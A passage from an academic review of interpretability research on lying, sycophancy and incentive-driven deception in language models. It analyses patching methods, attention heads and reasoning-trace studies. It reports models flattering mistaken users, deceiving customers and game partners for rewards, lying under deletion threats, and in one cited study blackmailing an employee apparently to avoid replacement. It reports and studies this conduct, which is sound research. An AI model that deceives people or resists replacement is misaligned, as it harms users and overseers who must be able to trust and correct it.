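The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation. Otherwise it can be wrong. For example, suppose M = a², a = 1 and δ = 2. The true effect is 3² − 1² = 8, but the gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured such errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects was 20% of the full range of true effects on a task about which of two named people a sentence refers to, and 53% on factual recall. In GPT-2, the estimate for one head was too small by a factor of 4.4. That head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate, so a study that kept only the top 20 heads by estimate would have missed it.

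Earlier researchers had found some of the causes. Positive and negative effects can cancel out, for example, and the softmax inside an attention head distorts the gradient. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change, and not to the patched component itself. They therefore add a second-order term:

corrected effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. In the example, the second derivative is 2, so the extra term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 8. Dividing the size of the extra term by the size of the first estimate gives a warning score, here 4/4 = 1. In one small model, flagging estimates with scores above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

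The correction works much better on some tasks than on others. Applying it in five small steps reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B from 20% to 3.5% on the task with names, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall, which resembles the questions used in studies of lying more closely.

Campbell and colleagues, Huan and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues ran real interventions, so these errors do not affect their results. The errors matter more for newer studies that use a shortcut to rank heads. *The Point of No Return* uses attribution patching, and Pandey ranks heads by how much their average output differs between two sets of prompts. In three models small enough to check, Pandey's ranking correlated only 0.41 to 0.61 with the effects of real patching.

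## Whether lying and agreeing with a mistaken user share components

In sycophantic agreement, a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Pandey gives two possible explanations. Under "blind agreement", training has taught the model to agree with users, and nothing inside it distinguishes mistaken beliefs from correct ones. Under "registered-but-overridden", the model detects the error as it would any false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway.

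A model that agrees with a mistaken user is lying only if it internally represents the user's claim as false. This difference also matters for detection, because a detector could read an error signal only in a model that has one.

### Where the user's answer takes the lead

In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues put a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before multiple-choice exam questions. They report that seven models with about seven billion parameters each chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average. This figure overstates how often the opinion changed a correct answer to a wrong one, because the models could not answer some of the questions anyway, and a model that guesses will pick the user's option a quarter of the time.

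They used the logit lens to follow the models' preferences through the layers. If l(x) is the logit of option x, its score at a given layer is

score(x) = (l(x) − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

Scores run from 0 for the option with the lowest logit to 1 for the option with the highest, so if the four options have logits of 3, 7, 5 and 4, the third scores (5 − 3) / (7 − 3) = 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in layers 1 to 10. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer began to score higher than the user's answer, unless the prompt contained an opinion, in which case the order was reversed.

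When the prompt contained an opinion, the logit lens never showed a strong lead for the right answer that later layers could override. The lens results therefore don't support Wang and colleagues' description of the model's agreement with the user as an override of learned knowledge. Halawi and colleagues found a different pattern with wrongly labelled examples, where stopping the model early recovered some of the right answers.

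Their patching experiment doesn't show where the change happens either. They replaced activations at layer 32 with those from a run without the opinion, and agreement fell by 36 percentage points. The reverse replacement raised agreement to 47%. Layer 32 is the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so this patch transfers a finished answer, regardless of how the model produced it. The 47% is also close to the rate at which Llama agreed with users who stated an opinion and described their expertise (46% to 49%).

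Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, patched the same model at a range of layers. They used 400 questions that it answered correctly with a probability above 80%, and added arguments from three other language models for the same wrong answer. Llama changed its answer on 75.75% of the questions, against 44% when a user only insisted on the wrong answer. Patching in the residual stream from a run without pressure had no effect at layers 10 to 12, began to restore the right answer at layer 14, and from layer 18 restored 96.8% of the lost probability. The start at layer 14 is the more useful result, because a late patch should restore nearly everything. The effect came through attention, and MLPs had no measurable effect.

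Subtracting the average difference between runs with and without pressure lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 32.5 points, but the right answer gained only 10.5, and the rest went to the other wrong options. If the model had already worked out the right answer and the pressure had only overridden it, the right answer should have gained more.

When a model defers to a mistaken user, the right answer may even become unreadable in its activations. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three models on medical questions with wrong hints from people of varying expertise. The models deferred more to higher authority, and at one late layer the representation of the right answer weakened more as authority rose. The researchers call this erasure, though a probe can also fail to find information that is still there.

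Wang and colleagues found that a user's expertise made almost no difference to how often the model agreed, but this holds only when users described their own expertise. When the prompt attributed the opinion to a third person, Llama agreed with experts 35% of the time and with beginners 24%.

### Ranking heads by their response to an error

Pandey tested the two accounts at the level of attention heads, in twelve open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from five labs. In the sycophancy prompts, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The answer is wrong in half of the prompts and right in the rest. In a separate set of prompts, about different facts, the model has to judge whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls the contrast between false and true statements "factual lying", although the model is only judging a statement someone else has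 made.

Each head gets a score for how differently it behaves in the two halves of a set:

importance = ‖W_O (v̄_wrong − v̄_right)‖

Here v̄ is the head's average output at the last token of the prompt, W_O is the matrix that converts this output into the vector the head adds to the residual stream, and ‖ ‖ denotes a vector's length. If a head adds (4, 1) on average when the user is wrong and (1, −3) when the user is right, the difference is (3, 4) and the score is 5.

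Pandey then listed the highest-scoring heads for each task and compared the two lists. Each list's length is the square root of the model's number of heads, rounded up, so two random lists would share about one head. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so each list had 32, and the two lists shared 24 (75%). Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

For instructed lying, the prompt told the model that it was a dishonest assistant and should assert a particular wrong answer. Pandey compared this with an honest prompt in seven models. The table gives the share of top sycophancy heads that were also top heads for each of the other tasks:

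| Model | Judging false statements | Instructed lying |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 74% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72% | 62% |
| Phi-4 | 40% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71% | 36% |

Even Phi-4, which has the lowest figure, has ten shared heads, compared with one expected by chance. But in five of the seven models, most of the top sycophancy heads were not top heads for instructed lying. Pandey's conclusion that all three tasks use the same small set of heads fits only Qwen3-8B and Mixtral well.

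The score also ignores direction, so a head can rank high on two tasks while writing a different vector for each. For sycophancy and judging false statements, the average cosine similarity between a head's two vectors was 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B but only 0.43 to 0.56 in the other five models that Pandey checked. In most of these, a few heads wrote in opposing directions for the two tasks.

Actual patching gave mixed results. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10 and 11 of the 15 most influential heads, respectively, were the same for both tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 3 of 15 were, although the scores had suggested an overlap of 21 out of 32. Three is more than the roughly 0.2 expected by chance, but it is weak evidence for shared components in the model that most other studies of lying use.

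Pandey's strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from path patching. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, the effects of individual connections correlated at 0.97 or more across sycophancy, judging false statements and instructed lying. A few connections with very large effects can produce such a high correlation, so it does not show that every connection has the same effect in each task.

### Why silencing the heads increases agreement

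When Pandey set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements stayed near 70%. By contrast, when Huan and colleagues zeroed heads in a model that was told to lie, it lied less.

This is probably because the two sets of heads carry different signals. Pandey applied Gemma's output matrix to the direction that the shared heads write. One end promotes words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other "yes", "yep" and "agreed". These heads seem to supply the signal that something is wrong, which the model needs in order to disagree.

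Removing the heads returns the model to its default answer, both when the user is wrong and when the model is instructed to lie. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 2 by default and "no" has a logit of 0. When the user is wrong, the heads add 3 to "no", so the model disagrees. Without them, it says "yes". In instructed lying, the default is the right answer, and the heads pass on an instruction that lowers its logit. Without them, the model gives the right answer.

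The Gemma result doesn't fit Pandey's closing statement that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it. If they drove agreement, silencing them should reduce it. It did in Qwen3-8B, where agreement with mistaken users fell from 100% to 39%. In the other four models Pandey tested this way, the logits shifted towards agreement, as they did in Gemma. Pandey suggests that the direction of the shift depends on how readily the model agrees to begin with.

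Gemma judged statements equally well without these heads, even though they rank among the highest for judging false statements. The heads respond to falsehood, but other components must be enough to recognise it. Accuracy is a weak test here, though, because guessing would score 50%.

### Whether the error signal is present when the model gives in

Showing that a model registers an error and agrees anyway requires finding the error signal in the cases where the model agreed. Pandey calculated the scores by comparing wrong opinions with right ones, regardless of how the model replied. Gemma-2-2B rejected 72% of the wrong opinions, so its error signal could come mainly from those cases.

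Qwen3-8B provides better evidence. It agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set, yet a probe trained to tell wrong opinions from right ones could also tell false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. The model's activations therefore contained information about the error that its answers did not reflect. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the model used the information.

Pandey also used the logit lens to compare prompts on which the model agreed with prompts on which it resisted. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the gap between the two groups was widest before the last layer and then narrowed, which Pandey interprets as detection followed by override. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such peak. A gap between the groups cannot show that the right answer ever scored higher than the wrong one on prompts where the model agreed.

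*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) selected cases by the model's reply, pairing each case in which the model switched to a user's wrong answer with one in which it kept its own answer to the same question. Probes trained on four other kinds of truth worked on one another's data but failed on these cases. Pandey attributes the failure to the probes fitting details of their own tasks along with the shared signal. The labels also differ, since Pandey's probes predict whether the user is wrong, while *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests whether a probe can detect that the model has given in. A model could usually register a user's mistake and still fail to do so when it gives in.

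### Matters of taste, larger models and further training

As a control, Pandey used claims with no factual answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". In all five models tested, many of the same heads ranked highly. But the direction that separated agreement from disagreement on these claims was almost at right angles to the one for factual errors, with a cosine similarity below 0.14. The heads therefore don't write a single truth signal for every task. They may evaluate claims more generally and write a different result for each kind.

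Silencing these heads had little effect on whether the models agreed with users about matters of taste. Llama-3.3-70B agreed 6.5 points less often, while Gemma-2-2B's logits moved slightly towards agreement. Pandey concludes that the heads have no consistent role in this kind of agreement.

Mean ablation of the shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B had no detectable effect, so the test did not show that they are necessary. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, but the heads may also matter less than their scores suggest. Removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream, however, raised agreement by 10.5 points. In Gemma-2-27B, the same operation raised it from 10.5% to 100%. The direction separates wrong opinions from right ones, so removing it may simply have left the model unable to distinguish them.

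Pandey then looked at what changes when further training makes a model less sycophantic. Meta built Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B on the same base weights and changed only the later training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. In the newer model, removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 27 points.

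In a more controlled experiment, Pandey trained two models on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply corrected a mistaken user. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts still detected false statements about as well as before, with AUROC going from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on the same prompts with shuffled preferences barely changed these scores.

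Pandey describes this as training that masks the circuit but doesn't remove it. That wording suggests the shared heads cause sycophancy. But if the heads instead carry the signal that lets a model disagree, as the result in Gemma suggests, good training should preserve them and make the model rely on them more.

### An opinion that arrives before the answer

When an opinion changes a model's answer, the model has both taken in the opinion and selected a different option. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated these with a control in which the answer changes but nobody states an opinion. In one of their questions the right answer is helium:

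| Prompt | User's opinion | Label of helium | Label of hydrogen | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | D | B | D |
| With opinion | "I believe the answer is (B)" | D | B | B |
| Label-swapped | None | B | D | B |

When the labels are swapped, the model correctly chooses the new label for helium. A component that matters both for this change and for the change caused by the user's opinion probably helps select answers in general, while one that matters only when there is an opinion is probably related to the opinion.

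Chen and colleagues kept only science questions that met three requirements. The model had to answer the question correctly, track the correct answer through every swap of labels or contents, and change its answer in response to at least one wrong opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 32.8% of the questions that met the first two requirements also met the third.

They then copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far this restored the original answer. In the label-swapped run, the patch did almost nothing before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer, and then suddenly had a large effect. In the run with an opinion, the patch began to work around layer 12. Between layers 12 and 16, the last token therefore already holds information from the opinion that will influence the answer, although the logit lens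 does not yet show any option ahead.

Patching individual attention heads revealed two groups. Heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both comparisons (a correlation of 0.85), so they probably retrieve answers whether or not the user gives an opinion. A few earlier heads had a strong effect only when the user gave an opinion. Probes on these "opinion heads" could recover the option the user had named but did poorly at recovering the correct one.

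Copying the outputs of four opinion heads from plain runs reduced sycophancy on the selected questions from 100% to 13.5%. Zeroing a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the prompt included a wrong opinion, and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 points. The signal was spread across more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where copying the outputs of ten heads reduced sycophancy to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

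The opinion heads do more than copy a letter. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options, and again when the user described the answer without naming it, such as calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The opinion heads also do not seem to carry the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues moved a head's output into an unrelated question, answer-retrieval heads made the original question's answer more likely, but opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect. This suggests that an opinion head carries a pointer to something in its own prompt, which later heads use to find the answer.

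*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for persuasive text. Heads in shallow layers attend to persuasive keywords and change a feature at the answer options. A few heads in the middle layers then attend to the wrong option and copy it.

### Doubt without an alternative

A user can also object without proposing another answer, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Chen and colleagues found that only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same in this case as when the user stated an opinion. Some of the others reduced agreement when the user named an answer but increased it when the user only expressed doubt. Several of these heads encoded the model's original, correct answer, and the researchers infer that they suppress it, which allows another option to replace it. Gemma-2-9B gave in too rarely for them to run this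 test.

In earlier work on such challenges, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) also identified a few middle-layer heads, which attend strongly to expressions of doubt. The directions they found overlapped little with known truth directions. Pandey attributes this to differences in prompt format, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that doubt and a stated opinion work through partly different heads.

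The two behaviours also seem to come from different stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished chat models. They separated how strongly a model favours an answer at the start from how much a user's claim shifts it. If the right answer leads by 2 in log-probability and the claim reduces that lead by 1.5, the model keeps its answer, but the same claim would overturn a lead of 1. A model can therefore change its answer less often because it was more confident at the start.

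Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answers after a bare objection. Every version with further training dropped its answers more often than its base model did, even at the same level of certainty. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B were also among the ten strongest in its base model. Further training roughly doubled the effect of the ten strongest opinion heads but left the answer-retrieval heads almost unchanged. Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that base models gave in to stated claims at least as often as chat models in 10 of 12 comparisons.

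### How far the two results conflict

Chen and colleagues object that Pandey found heads by comparing wrong opinions with right ones, so the heads probably reflect truthfulness and not the opinion. Some invented outputs for two heads show why the comparison matters:

| What the head carries | No opinion | Right opinion | Wrong opinion | Wrong minus right (Pandey) | Wrong minus none (Chen and colleagues) |
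|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has stated an answer | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The stated answer is wrong | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The objection is sound because Pandey's comparison misses the head that carries the opinion. Chen and colleagues' comparison could pick up both heads, since the opinions stated in it are always wrong. But their other results make an error signal unlikely. The opinion heads encode the user's option. Zeroing them reduces agreement, while zeroing the heads that seem to carry an error signal in Gemma-2-2B increases it.

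Most of the findings are therefore compatible. A model may have some attention heads that bring in the user's answer and others that detect a mistake. The tasks also differ, since a model has to judge the user's claim to answer "Am I correct?" but can answer a multiple-choice question without doing so.

Chen and colleagues' account conflicts with Pandey's general claim that models register the error and agree anyway. In their account, the user's opinion redirects the model's search for an answer before it has retrieved one, so the right answer never reaches the last token and nothing needs to override it there. The model might still represent the right answer elsewhere, such as at the answer options, so these results don't settle whether its reply is a lie.

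All of this evidence concerns short answers. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) let models write out their reasoning first. Llama-3.1-8B then gave up correct answers to match a user's suggestion 25% of the time, compared with 51% when it answered directly. Tuned-lens readings at ten points in the reasoning showed some replies moving towards the user's answer and others moving away from it, so the model's state before the first word does not determine the outcome.

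The opinion heads may match the heads behind instructed lying more closely than the heads Pandey identified do. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found the most influential heads for instructed lying in layers 13 to 15, and the opinion signal enters between layers 12 and 16. Removing either kind of head tends to restore the right answer. Both may belong to a general mechanism that carries relevant parts of the prompt to the point where the model answers. Similar depth does not show that they are the same heads, but researchers could test whether they are by zeroing the opinion heads when the model is instructed to lie.

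## Deception under incentives in reasoning models

Most of the lies in the experiments so far were short answers that a prompt asked for. Many newer models, known as reasoning models, write out their thinking before they reply. This reasoning trace often runs to several hundred words. These models may mislead someone simply because they have an incentive to.

### Requested and rewarded lies

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares lies that models are told to tell with lies they only have an incentive to tell. Eighteen models played customer-service agents whose customers had a right to something, such as a refund to their card. When the prompt gave only a business reason to withhold it, the models made false claims in about 24% to 25% of dialogues. When the prompt told them to deny the customer's right and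 invent an explanation, the rate was about 69%. The gap varied widely between models. With distrustful customers, the instruction to lie raised the rate from 9% to 88% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 53% to 86% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. How often a model lies on request therefore poorly predicts how often it lies when it only has an incentive.

One-word lies and lies planned in a reasoning trace may also arise differently inside the network. The model has to compute a one-word lie before it writes the first word of its reply. A reasoning model runs the whole network again for every token it writes, so once the trace contains a plan to mislead someone, attention heads can read the plan from the text. The model also picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to an honest reply on one run and a deceptive reply on the next. Patching activations at the end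 of the prompt therefore cannot locate a decision that the model makes later in the trace.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning makes models more honest. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a colleague's work. Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models recommended the honest option more often when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the gain. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) reports the opposite for Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Reasoning versions of a Qwen and a Mistral model misrepresented their actions substantially more than the ordinary versions. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict, because the dilemmas ask for moral advice, while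 misleading an opponent is a good strategy in Matching Pennies.

### Five situations in which deception pays

Scott Merrill and Shashank Srivastava looked for the moment of decision inside the trace. For *The Point of No Return* they built five situations that reward deception:

| Situation | What the model gains by deceiving | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff, a card game | It gets rid of its cards sooner | Playing a card that does not match the claimed rank |
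| Maze guide | It earns more while the explorer stays in the maze | Recommending a direction that is not on a shortest path |
| Investment advisor | It earns the highest commission | Recommending the product with the highest commission, lowest expected return and highest volatility |
| Car sales | It closes the sale at the asking price | Concealing a known fault |
| Job offer | It may get higher pay | Claiming to have a better offer elsewhere |

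A program labels each reply as deceptive or honest from the state of the game, so nobody has to judge it. For example, a player who holds 4, 4, 7, 9 and 11 and has to play fives is bluffing if they put down any card and honest if they put down none.

Merrill and Srivastava tested four open-weight reasoning models in these situations. Three are versions of Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B that DeepSeek trained to reason (the "R1-Distill" models), and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

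### Whether every label marks a lie

The labels compare an action with the facts of the game and do not record what the model believed or intended. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge this and note that the maze label treats any slow route as deceptive. A guide may recommend a detour only because it failed to find a faster route.

Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the false claims than it sounds, because the prompts give the model relevant information. The guide's prompt contains the shortest directions and a warning that all others are longer. The advisor sees each product's return, volatility and commission, and the car seller has to choose between actions named "DISCLOSE_ISSUE" and "CONCEAL_ISSUE". The model could still make a false claim by accident. In Bluff, for example, it selects cards by their position in its hand and could miscount.

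A more serious objection is that some of the prompts come close to instructing the model to behave this way. The guide's stated goal is to maximise its earnings by keeping the explorer in the maze longer, so a guide that recommends a detour is following its prompt. The advisor's prompt describes it as self-interested and instructs it to maximise commissions. Also, only Bluff and the job offer require a false claim. Recommending a bad product is a lie in the sense used here only if the accompanying message contains a false statement, and the label does not depend on the message.

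To separate lying from ignorance, Liu and colleagues asked the model a neutral question before each dialogue about what the customer was due, and scored only the cases it got right. Without a business incentive, the models for which they report this control made false claims in at most 2.1% of dialogues, so ordinary error explains little of the 24% to 25%. The knowledge question covers only the customer's main entitlement, so a model might still be wrong about a fee or a deadline. For 15 of the models, the rate under incentive fell from 21.9% to 14.7% when counting only lies from dialogues in which the agent never disclosed the entitlement. A similar check would be easy to add to the maze by asking the guide which direction is fastest before mentioning its pay.

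Definitions of deception can matter even more than errors. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four models choose between four rooms. Three held food, which was worth more to a player who did not share it, and a player who chose the fourth, the "death room", lost a point. Only one player knew which room that was. Across eight leading models, the informed model acted deceptively in 73% of the 392 runs, but the definition includes staying silent. Just one run fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the model's own knowledge. Far more often, the informed model proposed the death room to someone else or withheld what it knew.

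In another version, every player knew that one of them was informed. Deception became much rarer in six of the eight models, but the number of runs in the false-statement category rose from one to 42. In 39 of these, the informed model denied having the information when another player asked, so direct questions can lead a model from concealing information to lying about it.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, removed the stated incentive and measured the mismatch between a model's belief and its answer on reasoning questions. For most of their 16 models, the mismatch grew as the questions became harder. Either deception or error could produce this pattern.

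### Finding the sentence where a trace turns

Merrill and Srivastava first sampled replies from the same game state until they had an honest one and a deceptive one. They then cut each trace after a chosen sentence, kept the text up to that point fixed, and had the model finish it 50 times. If p(k) is the share of continuations from sentence k that end in deception, then

jump at sentence k = p(k) − p(k−1)

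Merrill and Srivastava compare the share of continuations that deceive before and after a sentence. They treat a rise of more than 0.3 as a commitment to deception and a fall of more than 0.3 as a commitment to honesty. For example, if 10 of 50 continuations deceive before a sentence and 30 of 50 deceive after it, the rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, which counts as a commitment to deception. With 50 continuations at each point, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.10, so the threshold is at least about three standard errors.

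*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) had used this kind of resampling to find influential sentences in ordinary reasoning. Testing every sentence in 100,000 traces would take a lot of compute, so Merrill and Srivastava searched for the steepest rise and measured only 14 or 15 points per trace. In a trial on 100 traces, 50 continuations placed 94.4% of the large jumps within one sentence of where 100 continuations placed them. The 50 were a subset of the same 100, which somewhat inflates the agreement.

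The deception rate can jump at a sentence only if the model could have written a different one that leads to deception less often, because p(k−1), the rate before sentence k, already averages over every sentence the model could write next. Suppose that a third of the time the model writes a sentence that puts the rate at 0.6, and otherwise it writes one that puts the rate at 0. The rate beforehand is 0.2, so the first sentence raises it by 0.4 and the second lowers it by 0.2. If 45 of 50 continuations deceive from the start, the rate is already 0.9, and no later sentence can raise it more than 0.1 above that.

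These are the results for the four models. The position is the average point in the trace where the first jump towards deception occurs:

| Model | Deceptive traces with a jump | Position of the jump | Honest traces with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

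On average, only about 35% of deceptive traces contain a jump, so models usually don't commit to deception suddenly. In the rest, the model may have leaned towards deception from the beginning or moved there in smaller steps. The rate also varies with the situation. Qwen-7B jumped in 81.8% of its deceptive traces as a maze guide, while Qwen-14B jumped in 2.0% of its deceptive traces about the job offer. These rates cover only game states that produced both honest and deceptive replies, which excludes states in which a model always deceives.

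When a jump does occur, people can usually recognise it. Merrill and Srivastava showed crowd workers 100 excerpts from traces that ended in deception. When the excerpt stopped just before the jump, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and otherwise found the outcome unclear. When it included the sentence at the jump, the majority predicted deception in 78.7% of cases.

A reasoning trace may show little sign of deception before it reveals the decision. Yuan and colleagues cut off traces by Gemma-3-27B just before that point and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the decision. Gemini correctly identified about 97% of the traces that led to honest recommendations but only 53% of those that led to deceptive ones. The sample was half honest and half deceptive, so the second figure is close to guessing. Many of the traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

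A model's stated reason for deceiving may also have little effect on its decision. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which reasoning models sometimes blackmail an employee, apparently to avoid being replaced. For each sentence in a reasoning trace, they resampled the continuation 100 times. Because models often repeat an idea after it is deleted, they looked at continuations in which the idea never reappeared. Removing statements about self-preservation hardly changed how often the models blackmailed the employee, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

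Macar and colleagues also found influences that build up gradually, without a jump. They gave a reasoning model exam questions with a hint at a wrong answer and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first part of each trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Some of the deceptive traces without a jump may also have developed gradually.

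### Predicting the turn in a new situation

If the sentences at which models commit to deception share an internal signature, a classifier should recognise them in unfamiliar situations. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four situations and tested them on the fifth. These are the ranges of average AUROC across the four models:

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words in the latest sentence or the trace so far | 0.470–0.544 |
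| Final-layer activations | 0.645–0.714 |
| Attention patterns | 0.641–0.729 |
| Attention patterns and compressed activations | 0.701–0.755 |

Words transfer poorly because the vocabulary changes with the situation. Qwen-7B's commitments involve words such as "commission" for the advisor and "conceal" for the car seller. The most useful attention features measure how the last token divides its attention between its own sentence and earlier text, and how this balance changes from one sentence to the next.

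Most sentences contain no jump, so a detector based on these scores would often flag sentences without one, even at an AUROC of 0.755. The same attention features predict commitments to honesty, with AUROCs of 0.660 to 0.711, so they may respond to the model reaching any decision, whether honest or deceptive.

### Replacing the output of selected heads

To test for causes, Merrill and Srivastava used activation patching. At each jump, they paired the deceptive sentence with an honest one the model had written from the same opening. While the network processed the deceptive sentence, they replaced the outputs of certain attention heads with those from the honest sentence. They measured how much the probability of the deceptive sentence fell.

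The measure is the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities. If a sentence has three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, their product is 0.16 and the measure is its cube root, 0.54. Halving each probability halves the measure to 0.27, but reduces the probability of the whole sentence from 0.16 to 0.02. The measure applies only to that exact wording, so the model might still express the same plan in other words.

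Merrill and Srivastava chose the heads using Bluff alone, taking the smallest set they tried that reduced the measure by at least half on a validation sample. On new Bluff examples, patching these heads reduced it by 45.5% to 75.4%. The next table gives the average reductions in the other situations, where the last three columns are controls:

| Model | Heads patched (share of all) | Honest activations | Random heads, same layers | Deceptive activations from other traces | Push towards deception |
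|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 12.8% | 18.7% | 10.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 10.4% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 4.7% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 31.4% | 69.1% | 50.6% |

In every model, the selected heads matter much more than random ones. The other two controls keep the selected heads but change what goes into them. One inserts activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces, and the other adds a direction that points from honesty to deception. If the effect depends on honest information, neither control should have much impact.

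GPT-OSS-20B does badly on both controls. Pushing its heads towards deception should not make a deceptive sentence less likely, yet it reduced the measure by 50.6%, compared with 77.3% for honest activations. Deceptive activations from other traces reduced it by 69.1%, about 8 points less than honest ones, which is a small difference given standard errors of about 5 points on each figure. Most of the reduction in this model seems to come from disturbing the heads in any way. The evidence is much better for the two Qwen models, where honest activations had more than twice the effect of deceptive ones.

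As with the patches in Llama-2, the heads may carry the content of the next sentence rather than honesty itself. The honest activations came from an alternative continuation of the same opening, but the deceptive ones came from different conversations. A fairer control would use activations from a second deceptive sentence that continues the same opening.

Merrill and Srivastava also tried steering what the model wrote next, which is closer to practical use. In Qwen-7B, they added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations to the heads selected on Bluff, for only the first 50 tokens after a chosen opening. Deception fell in all five situations, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. The test used one model and ten openings per situation, chosen because they led to deception unusually often and cut just before the commitment, so it doesn't show what steering would do to ordinary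 conversations. They regard the result as a lower bound on steering's effect, since the model can return to deception once steering stops. Stronger or longer steering might work better, but it might also damage the text.

### Other internal studies of deception under incentives

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, report larger effects in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family. They gave the model a fact, threatened to delete the model if it revealed the truth, and added, "If you lie, you will remain operational." The model then lied at least 60% of the time on every topic. They also calculated a direction from the difference between the model's activations on threatening and neutral prompts, and report that it detected deception with 89% accuracy.

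This figure is not comparable with the AUROCs for predicting jumps. Wang, Zhang and Sun took their activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Their test mixed prompts that threatened the model with prompts that merely allowed it to lie, and the model never lied when it was merely allowed to. A detector could therefore score well by recognising the threat. The threat also states that lying will be rewarded, so it is closer to an instruction to lie than a salesperson's commission is.

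Adding the direction to layers 39 to 55 raised the rate of lying from 0 to 40% under the prompt that left the choice open, and 8% of replies broke the required format. In one of the steered traces, the model reasons that the user must want it to lie, and then lies. The direction may have made the model interpret permission to lie as a request to lie, which would make the result an instructed lie.

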